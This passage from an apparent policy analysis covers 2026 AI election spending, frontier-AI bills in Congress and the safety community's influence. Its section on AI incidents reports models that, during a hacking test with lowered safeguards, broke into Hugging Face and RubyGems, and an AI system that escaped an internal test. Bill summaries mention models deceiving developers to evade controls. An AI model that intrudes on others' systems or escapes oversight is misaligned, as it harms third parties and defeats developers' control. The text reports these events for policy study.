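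It isn't clear which side won. Leading the Future defeated Bores, the candidate it had singled out, but a supporter of AI safety took the seat. Molly White, who tracks the industry's political spending, had told Michigan Public that one junior member of Congress would have little effect on regulation, and that the groups were mainly sending a message to other candidates. If so, their success depends on how many of those candidates kept quiet about AI afterwards, which nobody can count. Bores thought the race had moved AI from a minor issue to the forefront of politics.

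### Why the win rates mislead

Apart from the Bores race, both networks did well in the primaries. By early July, 25 of the 28 candidates backed by Leading the Future had won, two had not yet faced voters, and only Jesse Jackson Jr. had lost. Public First Action had backed candidates in 11 races and lost only the Bores race, according to CNBC.

A group can get such a record by supporting people who were going to win anyway. White's breakdown of the 2026 results shows that Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was a favourite but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. Supporting likely winners still earns a group the gratitude of future legislators, but those wins don't show that money changed any result.

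Public First most plausibly made a difference in the March primary of Valerie Foushee, a Democratic congresswoman in North Carolina. It spent $1.6 million on the race, and she led by little more than 1,000 votes on election night, according to Axios' *OpenAI has good opening night in 2026 primary season* (2026). With a margin that small, the advertising may well have been decisive, but so may many other things, including her own campaign.

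### The November results

The two networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries, but by late October only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested races in the general election. Sledge's sources said this was because public anger over data centres and jobs had made AI money a liability to the candidates it was meant to help. Leading the Future's spending fits this explanation, since it put only about $10 million into the general election, mostly in safe seats. In October, OpenAI's Sam Altman said AI money in politics was clearly not working.

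On 3 November the Democrats won both the House and the Senate. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, published race-by-race results the next morning. They include these contests:

| Race | AI money | Result |
|---|---|---|
| South Carolina, Senate | Leading the Future: nearly $4.1 million for Darline Graham (Republican) | Lost to a Democrat |
| Michigan, Senate | Alliance for a Better Future: just over $1 million for Mike Rogers (Republican) | Lost to a Democrat |
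| Alabama, 2nd district | Public First: $960,000 for Rhett Marques (Republican) in his primary | Lost to a Democrat |
| Maine, Senate | Alliance for a Better Future: $810,000 for Susan Collins (Republican) | Lost to a Democrat |
| Colorado, 8th district | Public First: $600,000 against Gabe Evans (Republican). You Can Push Back: $977,000 for Manny Rutinel (Democrat) in his primary | Rutinel won |
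| North Carolina, 1st district | Leading the Future: $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout (Republican) in her primary. Guardrails Alliance: $612,000 against her in November | Lost to a Democrat |
| Nebraska, Senate | Public First: $263,000 for Pete Ricketts (Republican) in his primary | Beat an independent |

The Alliance for a Better Future, a conservative group, ran advertisements promoting AI. Stan gives a higher figure for South Carolina, $4.8 million, which was the most the industry spent on a competitive race in November. Annie Andrews, who had nicknamed her opponent "Data Center Darline", won the race.

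Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". The table gives this only weak support, because the Democrat won all six races between the two main parties, so party alone would have predicted those results. The Republican whom Public First supported in Alabama lost, although his district had been redrawn to favour his party. Gil (2026), in *AI and Crypto’s Election Spending Spree Backfired Spectacularly*, calls the night a "massive blue wave", and in such a year supporting Republicans was likely to fail whatever a group's cause. In Ohio, Sherrod Brown won even though crypto groups spent more than $64 million to stop him from returning to the Senate.

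Voters did show strong feelings about data centres, rejecting them in 40 of 41 local and state ballot measures, according to Stan. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, credits anger over data centres with helping the Democrats in important races. But people can oppose data centres because of electricity bills without having an opinion about losing control of superintelligence. Shaunna Thomas, who runs the Guardrails Alliance, had set a stricter test in October. She wanted candidates who took industry money and opposed regulation to lose, and people to recognise that as a central reason for their defeat. Some of these candidates lost, but the results can't show why.

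### Hidden donors

The most awkward criticism of Public First came from Transformer, an AI policy publication that often takes the risks seriously. *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them* pointed out that the group was hiding its own donors while its main demand was transparency from AI companies. The nonprofit had disclosed only one donor, Anthropic, whose gift could not pay for election work, so at least $5.5 million that had reached the super PACs must have come from donors voters could not identify. By November that figure had grown to $24.3 million.

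Public First Action declined to discuss its donors. Michael Cohen, an AI policy researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, who openly gave $500,000 to a Public First super PAC, said the arrangement "seems pretty standard". He is right about Washington, but that doesn't explain why a group that asks others for unusual openness should follow the usual standard itself. A better defence is that some donors have reason to fear their employers. Carson told CNBC that employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind had given money, and an OpenAI engineer might not want to be seen funding the opponents of a super PAC that the company's president supports. That could justify hiding some names, but it is a weaker reason for hiding the largest gifts or refusing to give even a breakdown of donors by employer.

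Leading the Future looks more open about its donors, since its main super PAC names them. Its openness has limits too, even apart from the Delaware corporations. Brockman gives in a personal capacity, which lets OpenAI say it is staying out of the elections, and the nonprofit Build American AI can keep its other donors secret.

### One company's money

Critics also say that Anthropic is paying for regulation that would help its business. White told Michigan Public that the political fight "really mirrors the corporate competition" between Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic answered this charge when it made its first gift, saying that good AI rules would mean more scrutiny of companies like itself, and that transparency rules should apply only to developers of the most powerful models. In July it went further and said governments should be able to slow or block the release of models that pose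 a serious risk of catastrophe.

A power to block releases could stop Anthropic's own products, so it is hard to see that proposal as simple self-interest. But a company can accept a burden that falls more heavily on its rivals. Anthropic already publishes safety policies and tests its models, so a law requiring both would be easier for it to meet than for a competitor that does neither. It also benefits from export controls on chips. The policies may be good for both the public and Anthropic, and the company's motives do not determine whether they are wise.

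The legal restriction on Anthropic's gifts is a partial safeguard. Public First Action cannot spend Anthropic's $40 million on advertisements for candidates, but it can spend the money on polls, staff and public education that it might otherwise have had to fund from other donations, leaving those donations free for elections. The size of this effect depends on what the group would have done without Anthropic's money, which outsiders can't know.

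According to Public First Action's own figures, Anthropic supplied about 40% of its money. That would make Anthropic the largest known donor, though the campaign would not be wholly its creation. Some of the remaining $60 million, however, may have come from Anthropic's executives, employees or investors. By publishing its list of donors, the group could answer much of the criticism that one company dominates it.

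The Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) objects to both networks. It counts more than $180 million in political donations from AI companies and their leaders, and argues that spending on this scale drowns out ordinary voters whichever side it supports. It calls for stronger disclosure rules and, eventually, an end to unlimited election spending by companies and billionaires. Donors such as Eliosoff and Cohen might agree with much of this, but they were deciding what to do under existing law. If they had refused to spend, Leading the Future could have attacked candidates like Bores without facing a comparable fund.

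## 2026: bills in Congress after a summer of AI incidents

Congress began drafting rules for frontier models months before the November 2026 elections, which donors on both sides hoped to influence. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) traces the change in mood to April, when Anthropic announced its Mythos model. He sees it most clearly in the Trump administration, which had dismissed national security risks from AI for months. On 4 June Jay Obernolte, the Republican who had called licences "the wrong path" in 2024, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a 269-page draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. By early December members of Congress had put forward three stronger proposals, but none had become law.

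### Models that attacked real companies

On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its models had gone beyond a test and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had been testing the hacking abilities of GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger, unreleased model, and had lowered their safeguards to do so, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Models Hacked Another Company's Systems by Mistake* (2026). Government testers often lower safeguards for such tests too.

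More disclosures followed in September. *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI* (Wimbish and Dayen, 2026) mentions two from a single week. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI's agents had attacked the software service RubyGems two months before they attacked Hugging Face. Anthropic said it had halted several efforts by scientists whose research could have produced biological weapons.

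In 2024, Representative Ted Lieu asked what harm a law was supposed to stop, and advocates could offer only forecasts. By the end of summer 2026, they could point to AI systems that had attacked other companies without their developer intending it. The incidents did far less damage than the catastrophes the safety community worries about, so they were better evidence that developers can lose control of a model temporarily than that they could lose it permanently.

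The incidents do not explain every bill that followed them. Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, a shorter version of their draft, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, but they had published most of the ideas in June. The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act is more closely linked to the incidents. Its sponsors, the California Democrat George Whitesides and the North Carolina Republican Pat Harrigan, cited an AI system's escape from an internal test the month before. No federal agency had advance knowledge of the escape, according to *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI*, published by Whitesides' office.

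### Warnings from inside the companies

Whitesides and Harrigan were also responding to *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement that more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed in July. It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. This request resembles MIRI's proposal that governments build an "off switch" before they decide whether to use it. The signatories included chief executives, co-founders and chief scientists, whereas no head of a leading company had signed FLI's pause letter in 2023. The new statement was easier to sign because it did not call for a pause.

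Whitesides and Harrigan's bill would turn part of this request into duties for the government's testing centre at NIST. The centre would track how much AI research models do by themselves and test models for this ability before release. It could also ask a company for internal figures, such as how much work its models complete without human review. But the bill ties this power to the existing testing agreements, which companies sign voluntarily.

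On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher, warned that AI "could kill us all by the end of the decade". *Ex-Anthropic Employee Warns AI 'Could Kill Us All'* (Welch, 2026) reports that several current Anthropic employees publicly agreed with him. One of them, Evan Hubinger, put the chance of human extinction from AI at more than 10%. Coxon told CBS News that AI development "doesn't look that different" from *Terminator*.

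Within three days, a growing number of legislators were calling for new rules, Reuters reported in *More U.S. lawmakers seek new AI rules after Anthropic researchers warn* (2026). In Solender's *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (2026), one House Democrat said Congress should "act with urgency". Senator Adam Schiff of California wrote in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026) that AI workers and companies had told him about an existential threat for years, and he doubted that all his colleagues had heard the same. He compared the situation to social media, which Congress had left to regulate itself.

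Coxon and Hubinger mostly repeated what Eliezer Yudkowsky had said many times, but their warnings carried more weight because they had worked at a company that builds the most capable models. The Senate's work was already under way before these warnings. On 10 September, Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that senators from both parties might introduce a safety bill as early as the following week, so they must have begun negotiating before Coxon spoke.

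California's SB 53 protects employees who report a catastrophic danger only if they report it to the state attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. It doesn't cover reports to an outside testing group such as METR. Government evaluators would count as federal authorities, which is one practical argument for having them do the testing.

### The letter of 16 September

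Senate negotiators were meanwhile working on a draft that would override state AI laws, give AI companies a duty of care and let the government block unsafe models, as Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. On 16 September, two days after that report, 20 organisations and five individuals wrote to the Senate's party leaders, John Thune and Chuck Schumer, and the other senators.

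Fewer than half of the organisations belonged to the AI safety community. Those that did included Americans for Responsible Innovation, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode, FLI and the Secure AI Project. The others included Consumer Reports, Public Citizen, Common Cause, the children's group Common Sense Media and the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative research group. The individuals included Alex Bores, Malo Bourgon of MIRI, and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the AI Futures Project.

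They all put their names to the claim that the most advanced systems pose "substantial catastrophic and plausibly existential risks to humanity". In 2023 many civil society groups had treated such talk as a distraction from present harms. The signatories made three demands:

1. The government, not the companies, should set binding safety standards and be able to enforce them. A duty of care is weaker, because a court usually applies it only after an accident.
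2. Independent evaluators should have to examine advanced models before companies deploy them, including inside the company. The second part matters because one of the models that broke into Hugging Face was unreleased, so a test just before its public release would have come too late.
3. Federal rules should be a minimum that states may exceed. This would protect SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act.

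The signatories called this the minimum they would accept. They said whistleblower protections and rules on children's use of chatbots also deserved attention. They did not ask for a pause, although Bourgon's organisation wants a worldwide halt. His signature suggests that advocates of a halt were willing to work for more limited rules in the meantime.

### Three proposals

The FRONTIER Act changed the most between June and December, mainly in how it treated state laws. The June draft would have overridden state laws on AI model development for three years, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026). Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the draft's attention to loss of control but opposed the override, ArcaMax reported. Bullock called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed, but thought the override would make it do more harm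 than good.

According to Policy Gradients, the July bill would have overridden only new state laws on outside audits, incident reports and risk disclosures for frontier models. Trahan's later revision does not override any stronger state laws. She may have lost support because of that change. The July version had three sponsors from each party, but Obernolte is not sponsoring the revised version. Trahan says she and Obernolte are still talking.

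Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy published an outline of the SAFE AI Act on 19 November and a discussion draft soon afterwards. Maloy, from Utah, is the only Republican behind any of the three proposals. The table follows the comparison in *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), and a dash marks a point that it does not cover.

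| | FRONTIER Act, revised | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act, draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead sponsors | Trahan | Schiff | Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy |
| Regulator | New one in the Commerce Department | New one in the Commerce Department | New one in the Commerce Department |
| Who tests models | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
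| Binding federal safety standards | No | Approval needed before release | Yes |
| Power to block a model | Yes | Yes, by refusing approval | Yes, including emergency orders |
| Liability | – | – | Developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties |
| Stronger state laws | Remain in force | Remain in force | Remain in force |
| Start date | Main rules due within 180 days, in the July version | – | Emergency orders almost at once, most other duties after 18 months |

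The FRONTIER Act does not meet the September letter's first demand because it sets no binding federal safety standards. Under its July version, however, a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would write minimum requirements for companies' own safety plans and license the private verifiers, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). The same document defines four kinds of "critical safety incident": theft of or unauthorised access to a model's weights, harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control, and a model deceiving its developer to get around controls. Such deception does not count if it happens within a designed test. The Hugging Face break-in began in a test, so a regulator would probably have had to treat it as a loss of control.

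### Who should test, and who must prove what

Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI governance group Fathom, prefers private verifiers. He argued in a statement published by Capitol Releases that a competitive market of verifiers could keep up with the technology better than fixed rules. Verifiers might compete by being lenient, however, as credit-rating agencies did before the 2008 financial crisis. A licence that the government can withdraw offers some protection, provided somebody checks the verifiers' work.

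Government evaluators don't have to please customers, but the government must hire them. Placing qualified people in every leading company would cost far more than the existing testing centre's small budget. The SAFE AI Act therefore depends on separate funding from Congress, and it could leave the country with a strict law and too few testers, as has already happened in the EU with the AI Act.

MONITOR would require a developer to get approval before releasing an advanced model, while the other two proposals would let the developer release it unless the regulator found a reason to block it. If the regulator were slow or short of staff, MONITOR would delay safe models, and the other two would let dangerous ones through. Which mistake is worse depends on how likely a new model is to cause irreversible harm, the question that had divided supporters and opponents of SB 1047.

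A licensing law would be less of a change than it sounds. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the Trump administration's "voluntary" model reviews already amount to licensing, although Trump's executive order of 2 June says that nothing in the relevant section authorises a mandatory licence. Hashim and colleagues likewise say MONITOR would formalise the administration's current practice. A statute could give companies published criteria, and the next president could not revoke it alone, as Trump revoked Biden's order.

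### A speed limit for AI development

The SAFE AI Act is the only one of the three that directly addresses how fast companies improve their models. The testing centre could require a developer to set and obey "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities", or to limit what it puts into developing new models. The centre could also require a minimum level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that it could in effect ban fully automated AI research, in which AI systems design their successors without people.

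The provision comes close to what the 1,300 employees requested, but there is no agreed unit for measuring capabilities. A limit on computing power would loosen over time, like the threshold in Biden's order. Test scores measure capabilities more directly, but a company could keep them low by training less on the tested skills. A limit on automated research would be easier to check, because evaluators inside a company could see how much of the work people still do.

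The proposal's liability rule would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions, which would give victims such as Hugging Face a clearer claim. The main federal law against hacking punishes people who intentionally enter a computer without permission, and OpenAI did not intend its models to enter Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face could sue for negligence, but it would have to show that OpenAI had been careless. The rule would also give developers a stronger reason to contain their tests.

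The draft's greatest weakness is how long it would take to come into force. If Congress passed it in January 2027, most of it would take effect in July 2028. Officials could issue emergency orders much sooner, but to use them well they would need to know what the companies were building, and the new inspections would not yet have begun.

### Who backed the bills

Endorsements for the July FRONTIER Act came from outside the core of the AI safety community. Fathom and the conservative Alliance for a Better Future both supported it. In the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Beyer said the SAFE AI Act's sponsors were still seeking advice from "experts and safety leaders". Jacobs called the proposal "a floor – not a ceiling" for the states, the position the September letter had demanded.

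Safety groups found more allies on the narrower subject of security. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode and the Alliance for Secure AI endorsed the Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act. Google and the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, also endorsed it, according to the Office of Rep. George Whitesides. Its sponsors included Schiff and the Indiana Republican Jim Banks. Companies and Trump's allies could evidently work with the community on security, but this is weak evidence of whether they would accept a regulator that can stop a release.

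### Anthropic's own bill

In October, *Politico* published a draft bill that Anthropic had been privately showing to legislators. Under the draft, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. The draft would also override some state laws, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). Anthropic confirmed the draft and said it contained sensible policies that the company had advocated since June.

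Nothing reported about the Hugging Face break-in came near the threshold of $1 billion in damage or 50 casualties. Officials could have blocked the models only by showing that far worse harm was imminent, which is hard to do in advance.

Hashim (2026) argued in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the draft was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make it legally harder than it already was to stop a dangerous model. Many safety advocates also criticised the draft. Anthropic could answer that a narrow blocking power has a better chance of passing and is harder for a president to abuse. But in February it had said it opposed overriding state laws without a stronger federal standard, and a draft with such a narrow power is hard to present as that standard.

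Anthropic's draft gave some support to a claim by Thomas Massie, an outgoing Republican representative from Kentucky, that technology executives write the laws that regulate them and set up PACs to fund politicians. Massie was replying to a post on X in which Dario Amodei said he would be advocating strong safeguards in the coming months. Massie doubted that Congress would ever "bite the hand that feeds it", according to Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026).

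Massie was right that a company had written a bill about itself and that the industry had spent heavily on the midterms. His prediction about Congress fits the later proposals less well. All three proposals leave stronger state laws in place, while Anthropic's draft would override them, and MONITOR would require approval for models that Anthropic's draft would let a company release freely. Companies may still weaken the bills in committee, as they weakened SB 1047. Massie's remedy, a president and cabinet willing to act, would give the most power to an administration that could be just as open to lobbying.

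### Panic, cartels and effective altruists

Wimbish and Dayen, writing in the left-wing magazine *The American Prospect*, opposed the rush to legislate for different reasons. They thought Coxon's warning had caused "mass panic", the worst condition for making policy, and that the government could use existing laws instead. They also suspected the companies' motives, because OpenAI and Anthropic were spending money very quickly and a slowdown might suit them financially. In September Amodei had called on the industry to slow down and suggested letting the largest companies coordinate, which Wimbish and Dayen thought looked like a cartel.

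The cartel argument is the strongest part of their case. Competition law normally forbids rivals to agree to limit what they produce, and an exemption for the leading AI companies could protect them from newcomers. If a public body set the limits, as the SAFE AI Act proposes, the companies would not need an exemption. The financial argument is less convincing as an explanation of the warnings, since Coxon had already left Anthropic.

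Existing law can also do more than the debate in Congress suggested. Nuala O'Connor, a technology governance expert, told Newsweek that restraints might come through product liability and export controls, and doubted that any legal mechanism existed for a nationwide pause. Product liability, however, mostly applies after someone has been harmed. It can make developers more careful about foreseeable accidents, but it offers little protection against an accident whose damages no company could pay.

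Trump's allies attacked the people asking for regulation. Forlini reported that by September 2026 the administration was blaming effective altruism for spreading "doom". This extended David Sacks's accusation that Anthropic used fear to win favourable rules. The critics could point to real connections in the community's funding, some Anthropic leaders' personal ties and the company's political donations.

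Those links are a reason to examine what Anthropic and its allies propose, but they explain much less about why the proposals spread. The Republican senators John Kennedy and Josh Hawley had their own AI safety bills in September, and Kennedy's included an AI "kill switch", as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*. The White House was also adopting some policies the safety groups wanted. A body called the SI Force told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December, according to Hashim and colleagues. The administration seemed willing to accept outside checks on AI companies as long as it controlled those checks.

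### A caucus and a joint committee

In the House, Whitesides, Beyer and the Texas Republican Nathaniel Moran are launching the AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, the first congressional caucus devoted to the safety and security risks of advanced AI. Whitesides rejected what he called a "false choice" between doing nothing and banning AI. A caucus has no formal power over legislation, but it can organise briefings, find co-sponsors and give Republicans a way to work on safety without joining a Democratic campaign. The British parliamentary group for future generations similarly brought together members of different parties.

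Other proposals would create a body with more authority. In September, Senator Ben Ray Luján, a New Mexico Democrat, called for a bipartisan Senate select committee to coordinate AI policy (Keith, 2026, *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*). The Center for American Progress argued for a committee of both chambers to deal with automated AI research in *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance* (2026).

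Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, wants to model such a committee on the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which Congress set up in 1946. Slotkin (2026) said it should have "full power to pass laws" and oversee the industry. In practice it would write bills for both chambers to vote on. The atomic energy committee had this unusual power, so the House and Senate did not need separate committees to consider each bill. But critics complained that it grew too close to the nuclear programme it oversaw, and Congress abolished it in 1977. In 1946 the government owned the country's nuclear material, whereas private companies own the leading AI models.

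A new joint committee would help only if existing committees were the main obstacle. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) found that eleven AI bills had cleared their House committees over the summer, but none had reached the floor by 17 September. For those bills, the delay came from the leaders who decide what the whole House votes on. A joint committee might produce better bills and give members more expertise, but it could not make the leaders schedule a vote.

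Slotkin went further on 6 December, calling for an immediate pause on developing the most advanced models, building data centres and selling powerful chips to China, according to Popli (2026), in *Slotkin Calls for Pause on Advanced AI Development, Chip Sales to China*. Senator Bernie Sanders already wanted a pause and a ban on superintelligence. Opponents reply that a pause would let China catch up. Slotkin's proposed halt to chip sales would partly address this concern by slowing China too, but Chinese developers could still train on the chips they already have. Amodei said he would accept a verifiable pause only if it were "truly global", which he thought unlikely.

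### The Congress of January 2027

All three proposals have to start again in the new Congress, because unpassed bills lapse when the current term ends in early January and the SAFE AI Act was still a draft. Democrats will then control both chambers and decide which bills get hearings and votes. In late November, Senate Democrats were already debating how to act quickly, according to the Associated Press' *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly* (2026).

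They also have public opinion behind them. Newsweek cites a Quinnipiac poll in which 91% of Americans wanted safety guardrails for AI and 74% did not trust the leaders of AI companies. During the campaign, the progressive group Guardrails Action threatened "active, mobilized opposition" to candidates who would not commit to safety rules (Gold, 2026, *Progressive groups lay out AI demands for candidates*). But "guardrails" can mean anything from a published safety plan to a ban, so the poll gives little guidance on which bill to pass.

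Democrats can't enact an AI safety law alone. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, and Trump can veto any that pass, which takes two-thirds of both chambers to override. Supporters could attach a safety law to a bill he needs, such as the annual defence bill. Opponents of state AI laws tried the same tactic in 2025 and failed, even with White House support. Persuading Republicans is more direct, and Maloy's support for the SAFE AI Act is a small beginning. Moran has advised his party to answer voters' worries about AI with safeguards that still let America move fast.

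## How much influence can be shown, and what limited it

The two British texts of 2014 are a good test of the community's influence because they made their requests long before most governments took an interest in advanced AI. By 2026 governments had taken steps similar to several of those requested, but it is much harder to show that the texts, or the people behind them, were the reason.

### What became of the 2014 proposals

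| Proposal in 2014 | Nearest equivalent in late 2026 | Documented link to the community |
|---|---|---|
| AI in risk registers and horizon scanning | Britain's National Risk Register has called AI a "chronic risk" since 2023 | None known for the entry itself |
| Independent review, like the Stern Review on climate change | The *International AI Safety Report*, without costings or policy advice | Yes, members of the community helped to write and review it |
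| Anonymous government contact point for safety concerns | The EU's AI Office takes anonymous reports, and California protects some employees who report dangers. Britain seems to have no dedicated channel | Yes in California, where safety groups sponsored the law |
| Compulsory insurance for dangerous research | None | – |
| UN guidance on transparency between governments | No binding UN rule, only a voluntary network of testing institutes | Partial, through staff who joined the institutes |

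The National Risk Register is the public version of the government's assessment of the most serious risks facing the country (UK Government, *National Risk Register 2026*, 2026). AI was added to it as a lasting threat less than a year after ChatGPT's release, according to Digital Watch's *UK officially labels AI as chronic risk*. In 2025 ministers published a separate assessment of medium- and long-term dangers, the UK Government's *Chronic risks analysis*, which includes AI among its 26 risks. This comes close to what Beckstead and Ord wanted when they asked for government horizon scanning to cover long-term AI risks. In February 2026 the Cabinet Office minister Dan Jarvis told Parliament that the technology department's own AI risk register includes loss of control (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

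When the government added seven risks to the national register in July 2026, Defence Online (2026) reported that AI was making cyberattacks more sophisticated and more common. But listing a risk does not prepare a country for it, and in September 2025 the Centre for Long-Term Resilience had warned that the government "does not have the necessary powers to intervene in a crisis" (Whittaker, *Preparing for AI Emergencies*).

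The *International AI Safety Report* covers loss of control too, which ASIS International describes as a hypothesised risk. But the Stern Review persuaded finance ministries largely by comparing the cost of acting with the cost of waiting, and Yoshua Bengio's team does nothing of the kind. The community has come closer to this in its own research. GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) summarises an estimate by Luca Righetti, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI):

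1. Suppose that AI raises the share of science and engineering graduates who could make a virus as complex as influenza by ten percentage points, and also helps them to plan an attack.
2. The yearly chance that a lone attacker causes an epidemic might then rise from 0.15% to 1%.
3. The expected cost would be 12,000 extra deaths a year, equivalent to about $100 billion. This implies roughly 1.4 million deaths per epidemic (12,000 ÷ 0.0085).

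Six specialists and five experienced forecasters reviewed the estimate and arrived at similar middle values, though all were very uncertain. In 2014 the Future of Humanity Institute took its 10% chance of catastrophe from a questionnaire at its own conference. Righetti's figure is much better supported, but it covers only one kind of attack and depends on the assumption in the first step.

Insurance is the clearest failure. An AI company has little reason to insure itself against harm that it would not have to pay for, and lawmakers have been slow to decide who is liable. The European Commission withdrew its proposed AI liability directive in 2025, and the liability rule in the American SAFE AI Act is still a draft. The British government accepted requests that cost little and put no duty on anyone, such as an entry in a register. An insurance rule would have made particular institutions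 pay, giving them a strong reason to oppose it.

### Proof that someone held the pen

A policy that resembles an earlier request is weak evidence of influence, because other people may have asked for the same thing or officials may have thought of it themselves. The evidence is stronger if a member of the community took part in the drafting. GovAI's Markus Anderljung was a vice-chair of the group that drew up the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice. RAND staff reportedly helped to draft Biden's executive order, and Encode and the Secure AI Project sponsored California's SB 53. The community probably changed the text in all three cases, but this doesn't show that there would have been no code, order or law without it.

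The ambiguity of the word "safety" also makes influence harder to show. Wang's *Contesting AI Safety* (2024) compares two American documents that define it differently. The White House used it in the 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights to mean protection from harms, such as discrimination, that occur while a system is working normally. California's legislators used it in SB 1047 to mean preventing mass casualties and enormous financial damage. A model could meet either standard without meeting the other. Wang calls safety a "boundary object", an idea that lets groups cooperate without agreeing on its exact meaning. Biden's order, for example, covered both civil rights and biological weapons. The ambiguity helps build coalitions, but it also lets several groups claim the same policy as their own success.

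### Years of groundwork or public shocks

If governments paid attention because of the community's groundwork, their interest should have grown gradually along with the community, and the countries where the community had worked longest should have moved first. If they were responding to public shocks, their interest should have jumped soon after each one, in many countries at once and regardless of who had lobbied there.

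The timing mostly supports the explanation that shocks drove government action. In the eight years before ChatGPT, the community's visible results were modest: a unanimous but non-binding resolution in California, a sentence on "non-aligned" AGI in a British strategy, and FLI's early arguments about the EU's AI Act. Within a year of ChatGPT's release, Britain had set up a taskforce and held a summit, and the United States had introduced reporting duties for the largest models. American legislators became interested again in 2026, after Anthropic announced Mythos and OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face.

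The groundwork explanation fits 2025 least well. GovAI nearly doubled its spending and the field was larger than ever, but British ministers postponed their AI bill and Trump revoked Biden's order. Tech Policy Press' *The AI Safety Community Exists but Its Impact Is Uncertain* had noted in May 2024 that the pause letter won headlines but did nothing to slow AI's momentum.

The shock explanation accounts less well for differences between countries. ChatGPT reached London, Paris and Berlin at the same time. Britain, where the community had been working for over a decade, built a testing institute, while France and Germany tried to keep foundation models out of the AI Act. The groundwork explanation predicts this difference, but the positions of leading AI companies could also explain it. France and Germany each had a young AI company that feared the rules, whereas the head of Google DeepMind,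 Britain's best-known AI company, had signed the extinction statement.

Neither explanation predicts which governments passed binding laws. The community's funders spent heavily in Washington, where Congress has still not passed a law on frontier models. The EU did pass one, largely because the Commission had proposed a general law on AI before the shock. Shocks don't determine the direction of policy either. When DeepSeek released a strong Chinese model in January 2025, many American politicians concluded that the United States should move faster.

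The two explanations work better together. The political scientist John Kingdon argued in the 1980s that policies advance when a problem suddenly gets attention and somebody already has a workable proposal. After ChatGPT's release, officials needed ways to decide which models to examine and people who knew how to examine them. The community could offer computing thresholds, testing methods and recruits. It seems to have had little control over when governments acted, but considerably more over what governments did and whom they hired.

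### People and money

The available figures measure different things, so the rows below should not be added together or directly compared.

| Measure | Figure | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Workers in AI safety, 2025 | About 1,100 | Full-time staff of safety organisations, including some in government |
| Workers in policy, governance and advocacy, 2025 | About 500 | Part of the 1,100 |
| GovAI's spending, 2025 | $11.9 million | One organisation with 40 full-time staff at the end of the year |
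| Coefficient Giving's AI grants, January 2024 to late 2025 | More than $205 million | Nonprofits, universities and individual researchers |
| US federal lobbying on AI, 2025 | $130 million | Lobbying by companies including Microsoft, Meta and Alphabet |

GovAI grew out of the Future of Humanity Institute and now spends about ten times as much as the whole institute did in 2014, not adjusted for inflation. In 2025 it received 18,000 applications and hosted 81 people on its three-month fellowships, or more than 200 applications for each place. About 60% of its former fellows have a longer-term job in AI governance a year after they finish. The community no longer lacks people who want to work on policy, but it can train only a small fraction of them.

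The lobbying figure comes from Bloomberg Government's *The Web of Tech Power Fighting to Shape the Future of AI* (2026), which called it a record. OpenAI and Anthropic then spent more in the first quarter of 2026 than in any earlier quarter. Such totals are hard to interpret because American companies and lobbying firms list the subjects they lobbied on but don't have to report how much they spent on each. To estimate spending on AI lobbying, a researcher must either count the full amount in every filing that mentions AI or use some rule to split the total among subjects. A technology company's total lobbying spending would be a much worse measure because it also covers work on taxes, privacy and government contracts.

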